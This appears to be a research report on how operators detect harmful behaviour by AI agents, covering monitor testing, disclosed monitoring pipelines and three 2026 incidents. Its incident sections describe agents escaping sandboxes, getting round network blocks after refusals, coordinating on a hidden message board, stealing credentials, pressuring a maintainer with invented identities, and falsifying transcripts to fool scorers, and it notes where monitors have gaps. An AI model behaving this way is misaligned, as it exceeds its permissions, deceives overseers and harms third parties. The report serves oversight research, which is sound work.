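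A test's starting state also affects how well it predicts harm. In another experiment, one agent began a task and a second took over its workspace. Harm occurred in 11.5% of these handovers. Testing the second agent from a clean workspace predicted a rate of 17.8%, and testing it from the saved workspace predicted about 12%. If the retailer reruns one of its agent's sessions, it should restore the memory file along with the database.

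The close match between reruns and live runs is good evidence for the method in these settings, a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline. All the agents came from one family of openly available models, and none was trying to evade oversight. The gates also acted automatically, so these tests did not measure how people respond. A replay can show what would have happened if an engineer had responded within 6 minutes, but a drill is needed to find out whether the engineer would respond that quickly.

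### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

Planted faults may differ from natural ones in ways that the tester doesn't notice. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied already calibrated monitors to 30 runs with no planted faults. Eleven runs failed: the agent quit silently in seven, made up a count in three and mixed in unsupported information in one. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing, and they raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy runs.

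Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. The researchers had also made the agent's choices more random than usual to provoke failures, which may have caused many of the false alarms. They planned a second study of 55 runs and fixed the analysis in advance, but it produced only two possible fabrications, fewer than the minimum of ten they had set, so they make no claim about detection from it. The result is still a reason not to assume that a monitor's performance on planted failures will carry over to natural ones.

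*DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well agents trace faults in data systems to their causes, compared its planted faults with real incidents and found no types of fault in common. Nearly all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message, while many of the planted faults were structural. Yet the three models tested ranked in the same order on both. This suggests that planted faults can help a buyer choose between detectors even when they give a poor estimate of how often the chosen one will succeed. However, there were only ten real incidents at first, and the agents were diagnosing faults rather than monitoring other agents.

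A tester can reduce the problem by keeping natural failures for the final test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did this with programs that scan agents' records for flaws in benchmarks. Natural records contained few clear violations, so the researchers created artificial ones to develop the scanners and excluded them all from the final evaluation. The retailer could develop its monitor on planted column errors and test it on errors that customers had reported. Those reports would still not include errors that no customer noticed.

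Using several sources of cases also helps, provided that the tester reports each one separately, because a combined score hides the differences between them. In *CatchBench*, the five security rules have a combined score of 0.654, but their scores on individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961. The highest score comes from the source where the order of the list reveals the answer. A single file accounts for 9% of all the permissions in the combined score. The best method's advantage over flagging everything held up under the researchers' checks on only two of the six sources, and those two had the least consistent labels.

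Natural failures cannot replace planted ones when the risk is rare. If an agent floods its memory with notes in 1 hour out of 10,000, as assumed earlier, a retailer with one agent would wait about 67 years for 59 natural floods. It could plant 59 in a few weeks and then use each natural flood to check whether the monitor detects natural floods as reliably as planted ones.

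## What developers report about monitoring in use

Anthropic and OpenAI also plant failures to test the monitors on their internal agents. They construct transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, such as sabotaging research into AI risks, and check whether a monitor flags them. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) assessed what the two companies publish about these tests and the rest of their monitoring. GovAI knew of no other company that had published such information.

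### From transcript to human reviewer

Both companies rely on offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after it has taken them. A language model reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Automated filters then discard most of the flags, and at Anthropic a model also summarises the rest. People read the remaining cases, judge whether the behaviour was harmful and decide how to respond.

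Cost explains much of this design. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on the small share that the light check flagged. Violations that the light check misses therefore never reach the more expensive one.

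Anthropic also saves money by sampling. The table shows the sampling rates from its risk report for February to July 2026, as given in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---:|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Reply only | 100% |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
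| High-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

At a rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads one call in 500. If it picks calls at random and can recognise harm only in the harmful call itself, it has about a 1% chance of reading at least one harmful call from an agent that makes 5 of them, and about a 63% chance if the agent makes 500. The real chance of detection may be higher, because a prompt usually repeats the earlier conversation, so a later call can reveal an earlier action.

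These rates may already be out of date. Anthropic states in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it has expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports wider monitoring after a two-week pause in some training. Neither announcement gives the new share.

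### What the published figures measure

To judge how reliably a company catches harmful agents, an outsider needs to know what share of all harmful runs people identify. The table lists the closest published figures, which come from the companies' own reports as cited by GovAI, Pistillo and colleagues, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | What is missing |
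|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 80% caught | Harmful test cases that a monitor flagged | All harmful test cases | Whether the cases got past the filters and reviewers |
| Anthropic: 1 to 2 in 1,000 flagged | About 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | An estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts on its most-used internal platform | How many flags were correct; activity on other platforms |
| Anthropic: about 50 reviewed a week | Transcripts that people read | About 100,000 flagged transcripts | How many harmful transcripts the filters discarded |
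| OpenAI: under 0.1% unmonitored | Traffic without monitoring | Traffic in the category OpenAI counted | Activity outside that category |
| OpenAI: monitor flagged every case that employees flagged | Employee-flagged transcripts that the monitor also flagged | All employee-flagged transcripts | Harm that no employee noticed |
| OpenAI: 0.001% to 0.01% escalated | Agents' coding runs that the monitoring sent for review | All internal coding runs by agents | How many harmful runs nobody reviewed |

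Anthropic's catch rate has a sound denominator because the testers know that every case is harmful. But the rate counts a case as caught once it is flagged, so it would still be above 80% even if the filters then discarded every flagged case.

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with its employees probably overstates the monitor's detection rate, because both are likely to find blatant misbehaviour easiest to spot. In an invented example, agents carry out 100 harmful runs and employees notice the 10 most obvious. The monitor flags those 10 and 30 of the other 90, so it catches everything the employees caught but only 40% of all the harmful runs. The comparison would give a fair estimate only if employees were as likely to notice the runs the monitor misses as the ones it catches.

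The number of transcripts that people read is also a poor guide to whether monitoring detects harm. Anthropic's reviewers read 50 a week, which is between one in a million and one in two million of the transcripts on its main platform. That might be enough if harm is rare and the filters pass the harmful transcripts to reviewers. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are harmful. The published figures are consistent both with excellent filters, which would pass all 40 to reviewers, and with filters that choose at random, which would pass one about every 50 weeks.

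Anthropic has done little to settle which is closer to the truth. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic states that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic sometimes changes the filters without checking how many harmful cases the new version misses.

OpenAI's escalation rate of one run in 10,000 to one in 100,000 is not comparable to Anthropic's review rate, although it looks much higher. OpenAI counts coding runs, Anthropic counts transcripts from one platform, and neither company reports how many of its cases were harmful.

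A catch rate also depends on how the test was run. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found monitors caught 80% of cases on average when they could read the agent's reasoning and 52% when they could not. They also report that, in Anthropic's test, the monitor it uses during training reliably detected about 90% of known ways to cheat for a reward. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its cheating over several rounds, about 40% of the tested cases fell below the threshold for severity. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hard. The 90% figure is therefore reasonable evidence about agents that do not know how the monitor works, but not about agents that can learn from its responses.

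Companies can also scan old records on a large scale. After its models had reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A first scan passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review, and the search found all four incidents that the company already knew about. Even if those four were a random sample of such incidents, finding all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search detects at least about 47% of cases. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it.

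### The detection rate of the whole pipeline

Suppose that the retailer adopts the same kind of pipeline and its agents carry out 1,000 harmful runs. The rates are invented.

| Stage | Share that passes | Harmful runs left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The monitor receives the run | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The filters keep it | 70% | 504 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 454 |

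The overall detection rate for harmful runs is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 45%, even though no stage loses more than 30% of the runs that reach it.

This calculation is valid only if each rate applies to the harmful runs that passed the previous stage. Coverage figures often don't meet this condition because they describe all activity. If the retailer monitors 90% of its agents' runs, but 40% of the harmful runs are in the unmonitored 10%, the monitor receives only 60% of the harmful runs and the overall rate falls to about 30%.

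Testing each stage separately can also err in the other direction and understate detection. The retailer might plant 1,000 attacks, half of them blatant and half subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, or 80% in total. The filters, tested on the same 1,000, keep all the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 70% in total. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 56% of the attacks would still be flagged after both stages. The actual figure is 62%, or 620 attacks, because blatant attacks make up more than half of those that reach the filters. The retailer can avoid both errors by planting attacks across all its agents' activity, including the unmonitored part, and following each one through to the reviewer's decision.

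### Five recommendations for better disclosure

GovAI recommends four figures that companies should publish and one condition that makes them informative:

1. The share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment
2. The share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
3. The share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
4. The time between an attack and its detection
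5. Planted attacks that resemble the real attacks the company is worried about

With the retailer's rates, the three figures would be 90%, 56% and 90%, where the second combines the monitor and the filters. Their product is again 45%, so an outsider could calculate the overall rate without learning how the monitor or the filters work.

Monitoring coverage has to be broken down by deployment because a high total can hide a gap where coverage matters most. OpenAI put its unmonitored share at under 0.1%, but its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

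From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biological content in about 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and the contractors who rate them. The same setting switched off the logging of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lack of flags in that traffic therefore could not show whether misuse had occurred. Anthropic later scanned the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to ai.rud.is. This case concerns people's use of a chatbot, but an operator could lose flags from its agents in the same way.

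Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole pipeline. Testers would plant flaws, such as a hidden way into a piece of software, across all agent activity and count the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. American regulators already require something similar in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories have to test samples whose results the test organisers already know.

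The single figure accounts for gaps in coverage and any overlap in what the stages miss, while GovAI's separate figures show the company where it needs to improve. A company could calculate both from the same planted cases. However, Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in agents' runs to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

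Reviewers' time limits how fast a company could run the test. Catching all of 59 planted attacks would be enough to claim a 95% detection rate, but if they arrived at once, they would take up more than a week of reviews at Anthropic's current pace. If they were spread over twelve weeks, they would take up about a tenth of each week's reviews.

### Time to review and repair

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring speed by time-to-review-and-patch, the sum of the three delays described earlier, from the agent's action to the repair. In the September incident in which OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot, nearly 90% of this time came after a person had started the review, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped.

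The companies publish only parts of this total. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that the company's monitor reads a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, and that staff are expected to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. If a conversation lasts six hours and the agent does harm in the first minute, the flag could come six and a half hours later. Anthropic reports that reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Anthropic's figures don't include the time needed for repairs.

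The figure for reviews within a week also covers only the cases that the pipeline caught. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that one of Anthropic's incidents occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic did not identify the relevant transcripts until August, while gathering records to share with METR. The review figure can be accurate despite this delay of more than six months, so a company should publish its miss rate alongside its review times.

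A sudden rise in flags could make review much slower. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as a sign that they may have to intervene. They acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough. A company could also make its review times look shorter by letting AI agents resolve flags without a person, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

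### What evaluators inside a company could check

Even with all these figures, outsiders would have to trust the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. In a pilot in March 2026, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in how Anthropic monitored its internal agents.

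Such evaluators could investigate most of what the published figures leave out. To check coverage, they could send test activity through the live system and see whether it reaches a monitor. They could read the rules that decide whether activity goes to a strong or a weak monitor, and check whether an agent can change how the system classifies the agent's activity. To check a published catch rate, they could repeat the test with attacks that the agent tries to conceal.

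Evaluators could also trace what happened to flags the filters discarded, and use the review queues and incident logs to see how long people took to respond. METR's account of its pilot does not mention assessing these later stages, so the human part of the pipeline remains the least tested. Evaluators would still not know about every natural failure, but they could investigate their own sample of unflagged transcripts.

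Even when evaluators have access, the public may not see the evidence. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence in METR's later assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic was redacted, and one planned check was dropped midway. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control of their reports and to state when a redaction affects a conclusion. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has committed to a continuing arrangement.

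### Reasons for limited disclosure

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version of its risk report. According to ai.rud.is, it wants to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This justifies withholding the methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the overall detection rate, because an attacker could not learn from it how to avoid detection.

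Coverage by deployment is harder to disclose because it shows where monitoring is thin. A company could publish broad categories and give evaluators or regulators the details in confidence. Anthropic has published sampling rates as low as 0.02%, so it appears to accept some of the risk of revealing thin coverage.

Monitoring systems change quickly, and a detection rate measured in June may be wrong by September if the company has replaced a filter. The company could label each figure with the date and system version, and repeat the test after major changes. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would be expensive. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident alone took six days on site instead of the planned two, and its AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

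Companies may also worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Banks and nuclear facilities already admit inspectors under strict rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, including company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival.

Legal and reputational risks are harder to remove, because an honest assessment may find something embarrassing. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies can check a draft for factual errors and publish a response, but while assessments remain voluntary, they can avoid these risks by refusing to be assessed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a US government body to set a common reporting standard, under which companies could disclose sensitive figures to officials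 in confidence.

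## Which signals exposed the agent incidents of 2026

Incidents show whether monitoring detects failures that nobody planted. The public record of three cases from the summer of 2026 is detailed enough to show which signal exposed the agents and how long it took to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal.

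### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents could install software from an internal package server, and some used the server to reach the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI's technical report shows that people or monitoring tools noticed something several times before anyone stopped the tests.

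| Date (UTC) | Signal | Response that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for ways into other machines | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
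| 6 July | The rebuilt server refused three requests to reach outside addresses | None |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to the package server | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the incident response still did not know about it or grasp its significance. The rebuild closed the known routes out, but the agents found another within two days.

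The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and expanded their access until 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and the correlation between several of them exposed the attack. The post, dated 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", so detection took roughly two to five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that slow weekend alerts may have contributed to the delay.

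OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first theft and concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the discovery of the connection to 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. None of the alerts OpenAI describes detected the intrusion at Hugging Face.

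These delays would be longer if measured from an earlier event. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. If the May incident counts as the first harmful action, OpenAI's alert of 19 July came 54 days later.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

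AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

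A review of all 122 runs then found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them, the earliest on 25 July. The activity had therefore gone undetected for about three days before the one-hour response. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic only after it had occurred, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

A maintainer of the project, rather than the alert, stopped the most serious attempt. The agent had invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

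AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates the disclosure to 4 August, so AISI told GitHub at most seven days after the alert.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* places the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

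OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, during a review of old runs rather than in response to a live alarm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its training incidents because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that intrusion, the case might have stayed hidden for longer.

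OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and staff saw the message about 35 hours later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

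The table compares the three cases. Both times in the last two rows start from the first harmful action.

| | Hugging Face | AISI test runs | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 11 July: agents obtain secrets from a production system | 25 July: earliest out-of-scope actions | 18 June: an agent gains access |
| Signals in the records | Refused requests; messages between agents; a server outage | Traffic through Tor; public messages to other agents | A failed attempt at another agency; a new test file on the portal's server |
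| Signal that raised the alarm | Correlated security signals at Hugging Face; unusual identity-related calls at OpenAI | Data leaving through Tor | None; OpenAI found the case in a later review |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | AISI's security team | OpenAI's security team |
| Time to detection | About 2 to 5 days at Hugging Face; 8 days at OpenAI | About 3 days | About 54 days |
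| Time to notification | 9 days, when Hugging Face already knew | At most 10 days for GitHub | About 83 days |

AISI's one hour is counted from the alert and OpenAI's 83 days from the access, so the two figures are not comparable. On the same measure, AISI took about 3 days to detect its agents' behaviour and OpenAI took about 54. AISI then notified GitHub within 7 days, and OpenAI notified Services Australia after 29.

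Faster detection would have removed only the first part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had found the access the day it happened but taken just as long to send the email, the agency would still have waited four weeks.

OpenAI says it now monitors training runs in real time and raises an alarm when a model misuses the internet. Kwon told the inquiry that this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to report another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case reported by the company, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or the alarm.

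### A new attempt after a refusal

In all three cases, an agent met a restriction and tried another way forward. At OpenAI, the rebuilt package server rejected three requests on 6 July, and agents reached the internet about 35 hours later. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent, which then found a way round them. In Australia, the agent that had failed at one agency succeeded at another. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports that it tried to get past a barrier on a government website without being instructed to. AISI's agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions.

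The records contained at least some of these refusals, since OpenAI could later date the refused requests of 6 July to the minute. But the alerts that OpenAI describes were triggered by a port sweep, an outage and unusual identity-related calls, not by refusals. OpenAI did not announce several independent controls to detect attempts to get round network restrictions until after the incident. At AISI, the agent's new route triggered the alert, but the monitor checked for unusual traffic in general.

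The signal proposed earlier for the retailer counts the different ways an agent tries to reach an object it was refused access to. This count would suit OpenAI's agents, which kept trying to reach the internet, but could miss the Australian case, where the agent moved from one agency's data to another's. To catch such moves, the retailer could group targets by purpose, such as by treating all databases of customer addresses as one object. Broader groups would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

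None of the organisations reports how often harmless runs contain a new attempt after a refusal, though this is probably common. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure and faulty configurations make it hard to ensure that agents can solve every training task as intended, and developers sometimes want agents to find a shortcut.

AISI could measure this with little effort, because it has 112 runs in which it found no out-of-scope actions. Suppose that the agent tried a new route after a refusal in all 10 harmful runs. If it also did so in 56 of the other 112 runs, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the signal would be weak. If it did so in only one of them, the ratio would be 112.

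### Coordination across many agents

Traffic on the message board is the clearest example of a signal that a monitor could miss by reading one agent's activity at a time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, an average of about 58 per agent. Each agent might have stayed under a limit on its own writes, while the total for the whole server could have risen sharply.

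The package server recorded this activity because the agents put their messages in the names of folders they created there. Responders had seen an earlier version of the board in late June, but OpenAI describes no alert on the one that appeared after the rebuild. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

A better signal might be the number of agents creating folders whose names match no known software package. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. An alert set at 10 agents would probably have fired about two days before the first theft from Hugging Face. But this threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody has published how often normal work would cross it.

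Contact between agents is not suspicious by itself. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and the agents first noticed one another through traces of ordinary package installations. Counting every unauthorised message equally can also hide a rise in serious cases. In a training run that helped produce the main model in the incident, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

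Some coordination between agents is most visible outside the operator's own systems. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. To detect this, AISI would need to compare the outside pages that different runs wrote to and read, because monitoring a single run would show only the writing or only the reading.

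### When detection comes too late

An alert can limit only harm that happens after it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset at 04:35 on 11 July and received secrets from the production system three minutes later. Agents had posted production credentials to the message board by 05:04, and an agent first ran a command on a production machine at 16:07.

If OpenAI had taken 30 minutes to flag the upload and another 30 to pause the agents, as its current targets allow, it would have stopped them at 05:35, an hour after the upload. That would have been too late to prevent the theft or the sharing of credentials, but early enough to mitigate the harm from the commands, the first of which came more than ten hours later.

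For detection to count as mitigation, the following has to hold:

time to alert + time to respond < time until the harm is done

Harm here means whatever the response cannot undo. If the retailer keeps old versions of its records, it can restore the correct postcode an hour after a wrong change, but that won't help if a parcel has already left. If someone copies a password, the retailer can revoke it to limit later use, but the intruder still knows anything they have already read. For harm that happens within seconds or minutes, the retailer needs a control that acts before the agent does, such as withholding the password or requiring approval.

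A timely alert may not prevent harm if the response is slow. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. At 15:59, they gained full control of another machine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. This case can reasonably count as successful detection, but the alert did not prevent those thefts.

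### What incident reports leave out

These comparisons leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten agents cause harm on the same day. Their operator finds six cases after an average of 20 days, and the other four are still undiscovered after 120. The published average would be 20 days, but the true average is at least (6 × 20 + 4 × 120) / 10, or 60 days.

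The number of missing cases could be large. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, and its review goes back to November 2025. AISI is also checking its earlier evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such a log would help, but it would still contain only incidents that a person or monitor had noticed.

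Hindsight makes the early signals look clearer than they were. Axios describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. But on 27 June the responders saw a port sweep during a test of hacking skill, where some scanning is expected. The evidence on 5 July was of an administrator-level compromise, which was much harder to explain as normal behaviour. Whether the earlier decision was unreasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published.

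Impossible tasks are another clue that looks stronger in hindsight. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of AISI's agents had also received faulty instructions that made their task appear impossible to complete without going out of scope.

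Even so, most runs on unsolved tasks probably never involved the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 worked on unsolved ones. At most 1,200 of these, or 27%, could have used the board, and the share would be lower if OpenAI launched more agents. Task difficulty would therefore be a sensible way to choose which runs to monitor closely, but a poor reason to stop a run.

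Investigators rarely collect the harmless runs needed for such a calculation. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident covers only agents that used the message board, because it aimed to explain how they behaved. It cannot show how often agents that never used the board did the same things. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the incident runs it tested, but gives no false-alarm rate for harmless runs with that result.

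The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but reports that none of them affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and its investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident. The evidence for when OpenAI's alerts and responses occurred therefore comes largely from the company itself, though Hugging Face's separate disclosure supports the broad dates of the intrusion.
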